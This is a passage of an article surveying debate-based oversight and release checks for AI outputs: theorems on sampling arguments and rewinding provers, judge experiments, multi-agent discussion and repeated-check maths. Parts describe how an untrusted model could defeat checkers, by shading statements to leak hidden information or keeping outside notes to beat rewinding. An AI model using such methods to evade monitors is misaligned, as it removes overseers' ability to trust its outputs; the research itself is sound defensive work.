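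The guarantee holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. In an online comment, Irving lists further requirements, including one he calls "A-provability", which means that Alice must know how to answer the claims correctly. He warns that without this requirement, someone could use algebra to re-encode almost any problem so that it seemed to rest on plenty of independent evidence. The argument would then count as stable even though nobody could work out the answers.

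Under these conditions, an honest debater can win without much more computing power than a dishonest opponent. But Li and colleagues point out that the guarantee is weaker than the earlier ones in two ways. It holds on average over a range of questions, so a few outputs may still defeat the checker. It is also a Stackelberg guarantee, meaning that Bob has a winning reply to every dishonest strategy of Alice's but may need a different one each time she changes her approach. Both are drawbacks for a release check, which has to decide about one particular output from a generator that may have changed since the last test.

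### Arguments that can absorb a few errors

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, published a protocol that removes both weaknesses for the same class of problems. Their running example is an AI agent that has written a social science paper. Suppose one of the paper's claims is true if most of 99 earlier studies are sound and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be misdescribed. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of picking a false sub-claim.

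If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 studies support the claim, a single false one would overturn the majority, and Bob's chance drops to one in 50. The protocol lets Bob win immediately if he shows that her argument is this fragile. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, because people should distrust a conclusion that requires a long series of fuzzy judgments to all be right.

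Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, measures fragility. To calculate it, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that any set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight of all the sub-claims that satisfies this condition is ρ. With 66 of 99 studies, he gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the errors are enough to reverse the conclusion and he picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, his chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ. He can calculate the weights and ρ from the structure of the argument, without knowing whether any study is sound.

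Alice then breaks down the chosen sub-claim in turn, and after d levels a human judge rules on what is left. If her original answer is true and she argues honestly, she wins whatever Bob does. This guarantee assumes that everyone agrees in advance on the rule for combining sub-claims, that Alice can solve every sub-problem she reaches, that her breakdowns never exceed the permitted ρ, and that the final human judgment is right. If her original answer is false, she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ whatever she does, provided that Bob follows the sampling rule.

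Following the rules is therefore a dominant strategy for each side, meaning it is the best strategy against any opponent. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, since Bob doesn't have to learn a new reply to each of Alice's tricks. The guarantee also applies to every individual question.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single debate catches a false answer at least one time in 64. An honest Alice never loses, so one loss is conclusive, and about 190 debates with fresh random choices would catch a false answer 95% of the time. That is still far fewer debates than the 970,299 claims at the lowest level of the tree. Each extra level divides the guaranteed chance per debate by four, so with six levels it is one in 4,096. Adding levels makes the judge's question easier but less likely to concern an actual error.

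Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better without further assumptions. They assume that the only way to learn a human judgment is to ask for it, that each claim at the lowest level needs a separate judgment, and that every step in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Even if the checker can see the whole tree, Bob and the judge together need at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ judgments to be right with probability 1 − ε. For ρ = 4, three levels and 90% reliability, that is 52 judgments. Proofs about ordinary computations avoid such limits by using the computation's code, but Li and colleagues doubt that this can be done with human judgment.

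The result is more useful for some kinds of output than others. If a conclusion needs every one of its sub-claims to be true, ρ equals the number of sub-claims, so a proof with 1,024 essential steps is as hard to check by sampling as it is to read. Arguments from many separate pieces of evidence are much easier to check by sampling. But a requirement that a report contain no false statement is like the proof, because a single error violates it. The checker then can't rely on random sampling and has to be able to find the error.

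### Doing without a truthful debater

Every protocol described so far needs one debater to play honestly. When the output is bad, the honest debater has to be the checker, and an operator may have no more reason to trust the checker than the generator. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) replaces the two debaters with a single untrusted prover, the model whose answer is being checked. Its protocols work only for restricted kinds of computation, such as robust computation, whose output stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the human answers it uses are wrong.

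The restriction makes spot checks effective. The prover supplies the answers it used. If its output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of those answers must be false, so a random sample of them will probably include a false one, as in the example of the 66 studies. With ε = 5%, a sample of 60 would miss every false answer less than 5% of the time. Li and colleagues show that, for a single step, robustness is a special case of low sensitivity in which every answer gets equal weight.

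The verifier also has to keep the prover from adjusting its answers as the questions come in. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the verifier saves a snapshot of the prover model after it has produced its record of the computation. The verifier asks for one entry, restores the snapshot, and asks for another. The restored model has no memory of the earlier exchange, so it can't tailor the second answer to the first question. This resembles the cross-examination of copies in the debates at OpenAI, except that the verifier asks the questions and there is no second debater.

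The theorem assumes that the computation is robust on the given input, that the verifier has already processed its description once, and that rewinding erases everything the prover could remember. The guarantee fails if the prover can write notes to outside storage. If the assumptions hold, an honest prover always succeeds, and a dishonest one, however much computing power it has, gets a wrong output accepted at most a third of the time. The number of human judgments the verifier needs is roughly proportional to 1/ε and doesn't depend on the size of the computation.

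Guan and colleagues tested an implementation using a simple classifier of handwritten digits in place of the human. The verifier made about 76 queries, whether the full computation needed 256 or 67 million. For the largest computations, verification took an eighth as long as running them directly, not counting the initial processing.

These savings don't extend to most of the outputs a release check would examine. The prover has to present its work as a fixed circuit, a complete list of elementary operations, which is possible for a classifier's calculations but not for a typical argument about a lease. Li and colleagues' protocol lets Alice build her argument as the debate proceeds, but it requires Bob to be honest, so neither guarantee applies when the output is free-form and the checker might be dishonest.

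### Right verdicts, unwanted influence

A debate can also reach the right verdict while influencing the judge in ways the operator doesn't want. A generator defending its answer about the lease might have several accurate quotations to choose from and pick the one that makes the landlord look untrustworthy. Holland and colleagues studied this freedom to choose among acceptable statements in doubly-efficient debate, where Alice's stated probabilities only have to be approximately right. She can adjust each one slightly up or down depending on a hidden fact unrelated to the question. Bob can't successfully dispute any of them, and the verdict stays the same, but the transcript now contains information about the hidden fact.

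Longer debates make this worse. Holland and colleagues show that the amount of information disclosed can grow in proportion to the number of exchanges and to the square of the shading, until everything about the fact has been disclosed. As a partial remedy, they have the cross-examiner look for small deviations that persist over many exchanges. This narrows Alice's options but gives the verifier more work.

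The theorem concerns the information in the transcript, whether or not the judge notices it, so it doesn't establish that anyone's beliefs would change. For a single release decision, the harm is limited because the verdict is still right. The risk is greater when the same judge later decides related matters, or when a person reads the debate to understand the subject.

### Debaters that have to learn the judge

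The theorems about debate describe how well the best strategies perform, but a real model has to learn its strategy from verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, observe that debaters who knew how the judge would rule on every possible debate would already know all the right answers. In their setup, the debaters know only a set of possible judges. They debate a series of questions and receive a verdict on each, but nobody tells them the true answers.

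Lechner and colleagues show that scoring the debaters by wins and losses can then fail badly. In their example, Alice has two possible arguments on a question with two answers. The strong argument leads the judge to the true answer, whatever Bob says. With the weak one, the judge adopts whichever answer Bob supports. Suppose Bob prepares for the worst case, in which Alice uses the strong argument every time. He will lose every debate, so every strategy is equally good for him, including always agreeing with Alice. One time in four, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. Bob agrees, she wins, and she has no reason to change, so on average at least a quarter of answers are wrong.

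The remedy is to ignore Bob's losses in debates that no reply could have won. His best strategy is then to contradict Alice every time, and the expected number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5, however many debates there are. This supports the usual practice of having the checker argue against the output, as long as its losses on good outputs don't count against it.

In another of their examples, even debaters scored this way are wrong half the time in the worst case, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues see cooperation as a promising direction for training, but their cooperating debaters share the aim of finding the right answer. A release check exists because the operator can't be sure the generator has that aim.

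Lechner and colleagues' results on judge error are harder to dismiss. If debaters can learn a problem with at most d mistakes when the judge is perfect, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to k times d when the judge gets k debates wrong. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels cause about k mistakes plus an amount that grows more slowly, so the learner's error rate eventually falls to that of the labels. In debate, the learner's error rate may stay several times higher than the judge's. Lechner and colleagues do prove an upper limit, an average of 16kd mistakes, for cooperating debaters with a suitable strategy.

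How much any of this can contribute to the safety of very capable systems is disputed. Irving, now chief scientist at the organisation Resolution, debated scalable oversight with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. In the published record, *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky begins with superalignment, the problem of aligning AI systems far more capable than people, and says he expects current human institutions to be unable to achieve it. Irving signalled strong disagreement. The theorems do not address Yudkowsky's objection, because they do not cover what institutions can manage.

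In his online comment, Irving writes that experiments on scalable oversight since the original paper have been too underpowered to detect the problem of obfuscated arguments. He hopes for more debates with human participants and for datasets built to provoke such arguments.

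## What longer debates have done for judges in experiments

The theorems describe debates in which every exchange narrows the dispute. In experiments, the debaters usually get two or three turns each and may use them however they like. Many researchers have compared such debates with consultancy or with a judge working alone, but far fewer have tested whether anything after the checker's opening statement makes a difference.

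### Hidden texts and visible problems

In the first tests with people, Parrish and colleagues (2022) showed participants short debates about difficult reading-comprehension questions. Neither one nor two turns of debate helped them answer. But Michael and colleagues found that debate had an advantage over consultancy for questions about science fiction stories. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got a similar result with language models as debaters. People who couldn't see the passage reached up to 88% accuracy, and judges did better when the researchers had optimised the debaters for persuasiveness.

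In experiments like these, a debater who quotes the text gives the judge evidence the judge can't get any other way. This advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, code and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on these problems, and judges who saw a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered without help. A release check is usually closer to this setting, since the judge has the question and the output, though not always the sources behind them.

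Letting the judge ask questions between exchanges hasn't helped much either. Khan and colleagues found that it made no significant difference. Elasky and colleagues found the same in a preliminary trial and left the questions out of their main experiments.

### One objection or a full debate

Those main experiments, published in May 2026, are the most direct test of what later exchanges add. The generators answered 976 competitive programming problems or 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid. Hidden tests or the correct grid determined which answers were right. The judge ruled on the same answers in four conditions: with the answer alone, after consultancy, with the checker's opening statement, and after a full debate in which each side gave two speeches.

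Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, because a judge who accepts everything can still have high plain accuracy. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for good outputs and one for bad ones. Each F1 is twice the number of outputs of that kind that the judge gets right, divided by the same doubled number plus all of the judge's errors. The check in the earlier example accepted 855 good outputs and rejected 80 bad ones, with 65 errors. Its F1 is 0.96 for good outputs and 0.71 for bad ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.84. A judge who accepted all 1,000 outputs would be right 90% of the time but would have a macro-F1 of only 0.47.

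The table gives the changes in percentage points. The last three columns compare a judge who saw the checker's opening statement with one who saw only the answer.

| Debaters / judge | Macro-F1, full debate against consultancy | Macro-F1, opening against answer alone | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B (code) | +14.0 | +18.5 | +1.8 | −35.0 |
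| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | +14.0 | +17.7 | +12.3 | −20.5 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | +15.7 | +14.0 | +33.3 | +8.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B (code) | +1.4 | −1.6 | +0.9 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 | +2.3 | +3.4 | −0.6 |

The last two columns show changes in a_g and a_b. With the larger Qwen models, a_b dropped by 35 points while a_g hardly changed, which is the result an operator would want. With the Opus models, a_g rose by 33 points, but a_b also rose. Opus 4.5 could solve only 29% of the puzzles itself, and without the checker it rejected good answers that it couldn't have produced. The checker mainly reduced these rejections. An operator therefore can't assume that adding a checker to a lone judge will reduce false acceptances, even where it improves the judge overall. For the bottom two pairings, any benefit was too small to detect with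 these samples, meaning less than about 3 to 5 points.

On the three pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94 to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen debaters, Elasky and colleagues also tried a simpler judge prompt and a judge as large as the debaters. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| What the judge saw | 35B judge | 35B judge, simpler prompt | 122B judge | 122B judge, simpler prompt |
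|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.788 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Checker's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.839 |

Debate's advantage over consultancy ranges from about 2 points to 14, because scores without a checker vary widely with the judge and the prompt. Scores with a checker stay between 0.83 and 0.85. Part of the headline result therefore comes from a weak baseline. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the generator's defence and work through its own example, which led the smaller judge to reject too many good answers.

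In the table, the larger model scores 0.80 as the judge when it sees only the answer, while the smaller judge scores 0.85 with the larger model as its checker. By these scores, an operator who can run only one review by the larger model would do better to use it as the checker. Replacing the checker with a second consultant, who independently wrote and defended another answer, left macro-F1 about the same with the 35B judge and lowered it by 5.6 points with Qwen3-4B as the judge.

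Longer transcripts occasionally made the judge's verdict worse. In some debates, the judge accepted the answer after the opening but rejected it after the full debate, even though the checker agreed that it was right. The judge tended to make up its own counterexample, often with an arithmetic error, and trusted that over both debaters.

These results come from models that were not trained to win debates. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, replies protected a weak judge from a combative checker, which suggests that later exchanges matter more once training has taught the checker to exaggerate.

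### Objections that the judge doesn't check

A good objection helps only if the judge tests it. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes one debate that worked and one that didn't. In the one that worked, the problem was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The generator's program treated a request as impossible only if s was below n, although the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a checker, the judge traced the sample inputs and accepted the program. In the debate, the checker pointed out the true minimum and gave a failing case with three nodes and a requested sum of 3. The smallest possible sum for three nodes is 5, but the program would treat 3 as possible. The judge worked through the case and rejected the program.

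In the other debate, the gpt-oss checker correctly objected that a program failed when n was 0. The judge wrote a table of checks in which the program handled 0 as a special case, but the program contained no such case and would have printed 4. The judge dismissed the objection with high confidence.

A review of the transcripts showed that some judges often reached correct verdicts in debate without doing their own checking. Among the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts, the share that included its own checking fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, as if it were leaving the checking to the debaters. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 67% to 53%. The three judges that benefited from debate did their own checking in at least 91% of their correct verdicts.

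Weak judges probably also explain the mostly negative results of an earlier study, which Elasky and Nakasako published in February 2026. They had GPT-5-mini argue with GPT-5-nano as the judge, and Qwen3-8B argue with Qwen3-4B as the judge. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. In nearly every condition, judges did at least as well when they saw only the proposed answers and no speeches.

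The worst results came when two generators each proposed a solution to a coding task and then argued. The judge, GPT-5-nano, accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it read no speeches, 39% after hearing two consultants and 90% after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako think that a judge who sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. A release check avoids this by considering a single output, but debate still did worse than consultancy on ARC puzzles with one GPT-5-mini generator. The judge was right 72.6% of the time after debate and 78.0% after consultancy. When the researchers generated four versions of each speech and used the highest-scoring one, debate did better, with 80.1% against 75.0% for consultancy.

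Faults in the benchmark itself can also lower judges' measured accuracy. Elasky and Nakasako found broken tests in 171 of the 1,140 tasks in their original coding benchmark and ambiguous instructions in 208. Their repairs raised the judges' measured accuracy by 20 to 25 points, a bigger change than most of these protocols have produced. The debates had helped expose the problems, because two models arguing over a solution often ran into an ambiguity in the task.

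A judge that can check a few claims may do worse than one that can check none. In an experiment from April 2026, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about invented continents for three exchanges. The debaters had a page-long description of the continent. The judge didn't, but could ask a separate model whether the description supported a particular statement. When it could ask no questions, a 70B judge sided with the dishonest debater in 1.9% of 318 debates. The rate was 8.8% with one question, 9.4% with two and 5.3% with five. With 20 questions, the judge made no mistakes in a smaller sample of 39 debates. For an 8B judge, the rate rose from 18.6% with no questions to 26.1% with two.

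Some answers misled the judge because they were too literal. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, so the answer was no, and an honest statement looked false. In other debates, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then trusted the rest of that debater's case. The same could happen in a release check if the judge has time to look up only two or three quotations, unless it picks the ones the verdict depends on.

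### Judges who already have an opinion

People often already have a view on the question they are judging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. They answered once before and once after either a debate between two GPT-4o models or a consultation with one. Each debate or consultation had three exchanges, during which the models could cite reference sources and the judges could ask questions.

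Over 448 sessions of each kind, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Among judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points higher, which isn't a statistically significant difference. Consultancy did harm mostly by persuading judges to abandon correct answers, which happened in 22.9% of the mainstream judges' consultancy sessions and 8.6% of their debate sessions.

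The consultant argued for the wrong side about half the time, but the detailed results allow a rough correction for a generator that is usually right. Judges sided with the consultant in 84% of the sessions in which it was right and 63% of those in which it was wrong. If debate's 30% error rate applies equally to both sides, judges using debate would accept 70% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones. For a generator with 10% bad outputs, consultancy would then give the right verdict more often than debate, 79% of the time against 70%, but 7.7% of the outputs it released would be bad, compared with 4.5% for debate. However, debate would discard 30% of the good outputs, compared with 16% for consultancy.

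Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges. After a debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as people. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when they gave it the human judges' personal details and COVID-19 beliefs and shared these with the debaters too. The small Qwen2.5-7B was right 70.7% of the time after a debate, 19 points more than after consultancy, so a weak judge can benefit from debate when the debaters bring sources.

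An October 2026 study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people and eight AI models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

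Judges who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while those who questioned a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but that group had started below the 50% expected from guessing. Its final score was 53 correct answers from 92 judges, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in eleven. Debate made people give up wrong answers, but the experiment doesn't establish that it made them reliable. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed their verdicts in groups, 61.3% were right after the debate, rising to 75.0% among the 27.6% whose confidence was at least 85 out of 100.

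Of the AI judges that weren't told what to believe, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which was almost certainly not chance. Claude Sonnet 4's drop from 85.3% to 79.0% could be chance, and GPT-4o and two Gemini models changed by about three points or less. Most of these models had much less room to improve than people did. Claude Sonnet 4 was still right far more often after its decline than people were after improving, and an operator choosing a judge should care more about how many errors remain than about how much the judge improves.

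When the researchers wrote a false belief into the models' instructions, the effect of debate varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, so it dropped the belief in some cases. The accuracy of GPT-5.2, which had improved most clearly without such instructions, fell from 16.7% to 5.6%.

### Models that revise towards each other

Many papers use the word "debate" for a cooperative procedure with no separate judge and no model assigned to object. Several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. After a few exchanges, the most common answer becomes the final answer. An operator could build a release check this way by asking several models whether an output is acceptable and letting them discuss it before they vote.

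Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared conferring with simply voting at the start. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. When every model could read all the others' answers, the average accuracy in per cent was as follows:

| Model | One copy alone | Vote without discussion | After 2 exchanges | After 3 | After 5 |
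|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |

Voting accounts for most of the improvement over a single copy of the model, and longer discussions lost more of that improvement. Arithmetic problems skew the Qwen figures, because voting got 99% of them right and five-exchange discussions only 67%. Without arithmetic, two-exchange discussions tied with voting at about 73%, but five-exchange discussions still did worse, at 71%.

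Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with a mathematical model of how beliefs change. An AI model's belief is like an urn of ten balls, six of which carry the right answer, so the model answers correctly 60% of the time. It reads five answers and adds a matching ball for each. If the models it reads are also right 60% of the time, an average of three new balls will be right, making nine out of 15, which is still 60%. A particular discussion might leave as many as 11 right balls or as few as six, but the expected share stays at 60%. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The proof requires the average belief of the models being read to equal the reader's own, which holds when identical models all read one another.

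Under these assumptions, discussion can't raise a model's expected accuracy, but voting can raise the group's. If five models are independently right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority answer is right 68% of the time. If discussion first brings all five to the same answer, the majority answer is no more accurate than a single model's.

This argument assumes that models count answers without weighing the reasons for them, so it can't show that real models would learn nothing from good reasons. Replies to the argument have added something that favours the truth, which makes the expected belief in the right answer rise. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), models give more weight to confident answers, which helps if confident answers are more often right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) relies on training that makes each model's private criticism of what it reads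 point towards the right answer. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale alongside a proof by Hu and colleagues (2025) that discussion can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. In that account, it helps if at least one of the answers already points strongly to the truth.

None of these proofs contradicts the martingale theorem, because they change its assumptions. Choi and colleagues made a similar change. When they used the answer key to stop models from abandoning correct answers, accuracy on formal logic after five exchanges rose from 50% to 68%. Without the key, they had models keep any answer that matched the majority, or sometimes adopt the majority answer. This recovered most of the accuracy lost through discussion, but the average was still slightly below that of a plain vote.

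Some models can tell good reasons from bad ones. In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models correct or incorrect reasoning of equal length, after deleting every mention of the answer. For both models and both benchmarks they tried, the model favoured the right answer more after correct reasoning than after incorrect reasoning, which would not have happened if it only counted answers.

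Discussion raised accuracy modestly in experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who had groups of four slightly altered copies of a small model confer for five exchanges. Across four groups and five benchmarks, accuracy was 76.5% with no discussion, 78.3% after two exchanges and 78.5% after three. They also compared ordinary discussion with 20 independent votes, which take about as much computation. With Qwen3-4B, discussion scored 74.8% and voting 71.6%, but the gap shrinks to less than a point without one set of 60 questions on morals.

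One run by Zhao and colleagues shows why the gains level off. At least one of the four models began with the right answer to 252 of the 300 questions, but the vote was right on only 217. They call the difference of 35 "recoverable headroom". Discussion can improve the result by recovering these answers or finding new ones, but it can also change correct votes to wrong ones. After five exchanges, the vote was right on 229 questions. No model then held the right answer to any of the other 71, so there were no answers left to recover.

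Discussion can also favour whichever answer has the most supporters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges discussed their verdicts after reading a debate. A judge who was alone in being right gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was alone in being wrong adopted it 17.7% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, lone correct judges gave up the correct answer 18.7% of the time and lone wrong judges adopted it 25.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, but panels of seven identical judges didn't improve. People didn't improve either. Their accuracy was 63.0% before they discussed a debate and 62.2% afterwards.

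### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement depends on what the judge could verify. A certified quotation, an input that crashes a program or a grid that breaks a proposed rule lets a judge settle a point without trusting either debater. The people reading about mirror life had no such evidence and had to decide which side sounded more plausible. An experiment on detecting flawed research, published in November 2026, found no benefit from debate.

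Debate has helped judges of intermediate ability most, since they can confirm objections that they wouldn't have thought of. It made no difference for gpt-oss-20B and often harmed GPT-5-nano's judgments, because a judge that can't follow an objection gains little from hearing it. The strongest Qwen judge also gained little, because it could find many of the flaws alone. As models improve, the same pairing can move from one of these groups to another, so results from 2024 or 2025 are weak evidence about a particular pair of models today.

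How much debate appears to help also depends on the baseline. Debate looks better when it is compared with a weak form of consultancy, or when judges who start out mostly wrong are tested before and after a debate.

There is less evidence on length, and it doesn't test the theory, because later speeches in these experiments mostly continue the argument in free text instead of narrowing it. A single counterexample can also settle a debate about a programming problem, leaving nothing to narrow. Later exchanges might help more when the output is a long report and the opening objection is too complicated to check, but none of these experiments used such outputs.

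For now, an operator has to measure the benefit case by case. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the checker and the judge separately on a small sample of outputs with known answers, and comparing how well each tells correct outputs from incorrect ones. The operator should then run some short debates and read the transcripts to see whether the judge tests the objections or merely repeats them.

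## How much repeated checks gain, and under what assumption

Once an operator has estimated a_g and a_b for one check, the simplest way to catch more errors is to run the check several times and release only the outputs that pass every time. This takes more computation and rejects some good outputs. The gain is easy to calculate if the checks err independently.

Independence here means that among bad outputs, passing one check does not change the chance of passing another, and that the same holds among good outputs. The checks will still tend to agree on a mixture of good and bad outputs, because they respond to the same difference in quality.

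### When every check must accept

Under this assumption, a good output passes n checks with probability a_gⁿ, and a bad one with probability a_bⁿ. The bad share among released outputs is therefore

b × a_bⁿ / (b × a_bⁿ + (1 − b) × a_gⁿ).

The table applies this to the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, with b = 0.10, a_g = 0.95 and a_b = 0.20.

| Checks | Good outputs released | Bad outputs released | Bad share of releases | Good outputs lost |
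|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 855 | 20 | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 812 | 4 | 0.49% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 772 | 0.8 | 0.10% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 733 | 0.16 | 0.02% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 696 | 0.03 | 0.005% | 22.6% |

Three checks cut the bad share from 10% to about 0.1% and reject about 14% of the good outputs. Each further check stops far fewer bad outputs than the one before but rejects almost as many good ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, the first check stops 80 bad ones and rejects 45 good ones, while the third stops about three more bad ones and rejects another 41 good ones.

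Each acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is good by 4.75, so starting odds of 9 to 1 become about 965 to 1 after three checks. *Odds Law* uses this to derive a formula for the number of checks needed to reach a target. To get the share of bad outputs among those accepted below one in a million, the operator in the example needs eight checks, which together reject a third of the good outputs.

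*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* proves that another check lowers the bad share whenever a_g is greater than a_b and a_b is not zero. This holds even for a very poor check, but such a check must be repeated more times and loses more good outputs. If a_b were 0.80 instead of 0.20, getting the bad share down to 0.1% would take 28 checks and lose 76% of the good outputs.

If the system generates new outputs until one passes, rejecting good outputs adds computation. Each release takes an average of 1.29 outputs and 3.9 checks with three checks per output, compared with 1.14 of each with one check per output. Stopping at the first rejection reduces the 3.9 checks to 3.5.

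That can be worthwhile when errors accumulate. Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 steps, each depending on the last, and the system checks every step before the next begins. With one check per step, 2.3% of accepted steps are wrong, so at least one error is almost certain. With five checks per step, the chance of any error across all 1,000 steps falls to 4.5%, and each step takes 1.44 attempts on average. This calculation assumes that every step is equally hard. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* reports that in experiments with GPT-6 Astra, the rate of wrong answers varied sharply from one point in a task to another.

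All of these gains also depend on the checks making independent errors. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives an example in which shared errors make the failure rate after five checks 20 times as high as the formula for independent checks predicts. An operator can avoid assuming independence by running all n checks on outputs known to be bad and counting how many pass every check. But this takes a lot of labelled data. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of bad outputs pass all three checks in a three-check system, the operator would need to test about 300 bad outputs and find that none passed all three.

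### Majority voting

An operator who can't afford to lose 14% of the good outputs could release whatever a majority of checks accept. If a stands for a_g or a_b, an output passes at least two of three checks with probability

a³ + 3a²(1 − a).

For a larger odd n, the probability is the sum of C(n, i) × aⁱ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ over every i greater than n/2, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checks out of n.

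With three checks, a majority rule accepts 99.3% of the good outputs in the example and 10.4% of the bad ones, so 1.2% of releases are bad. Requiring all three checks to pass an output lowers that share to 0.1%. A majority rule needs 13 checks to get below 0.1%, but it then rejects only about one good output in a million. The better rule therefore depends on whether running more checks or rejecting good outputs is worse, and a threshold between a majority and unanimity is a compromise.

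*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) runs three automated checks on each piece of reasoning and reports how much passes all of them, most of them or at least one. In the example, requiring an output to pass only one check instead of all three would reject one good output in 8,000 and release 49% of the bad ones.

In 1785, Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently and each is right with the same probability above one half, a majority vote is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. The theorem doesn't apply directly to release checks, because their errors may not be independent. If 90% of outputs are good, a check that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, and so is a majority of a hundred such checks, because they are all wrong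 about the same outputs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives a stricter version that avoids this problem. In a criminal trial, each judge must be right more often than not both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. The judges' errors must also be independent within each of these two groups of cases. For release checks, a_g must be above one half and a_b below it.

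Unanimity can therefore work where majority voting fails. Suppose a check accepts 95% of good outputs (a_g = 0.95) but also 60% of bad ones (a_b = 0.60), because the judge is too easily persuaded. Requiring all of three checks to accept lets through 22% of bad outputs, and requiring all of five lets through 8%. A majority of three lets through 65% and a majority of five 68%, both more than the 60% that a single check lets through.

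These figures also assume that the system combines the verdicts without error. In 1952, John von Neumann studied how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts, including parts that take a majority vote and sometimes report the opposite result. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) restates his observation that three-way voting can't help if the part that combines the votes errs at least one time in six. Its output is then less reliable than a single vote. Code can count verdicts almost perfectly, but an operator who has another model read three debates and report the consensus should measure how often that model miscounts.

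The number of votes can also vary with how close the result is. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) samples answers to each step until one is a set number of votes ahead of the others. With two possible answers and samples that are right 90% of the time, each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds that the leading answer is right by nine. A lead of eight votes then gives about one error in 43 million steps, so a million-step task finishes without an error 98% of the time. For a fixed chance of completing the whole task, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The votes here are answers to a step rather than verdicts on a finished output, but this calculation also assumes independent errors.

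### Reliability amplification

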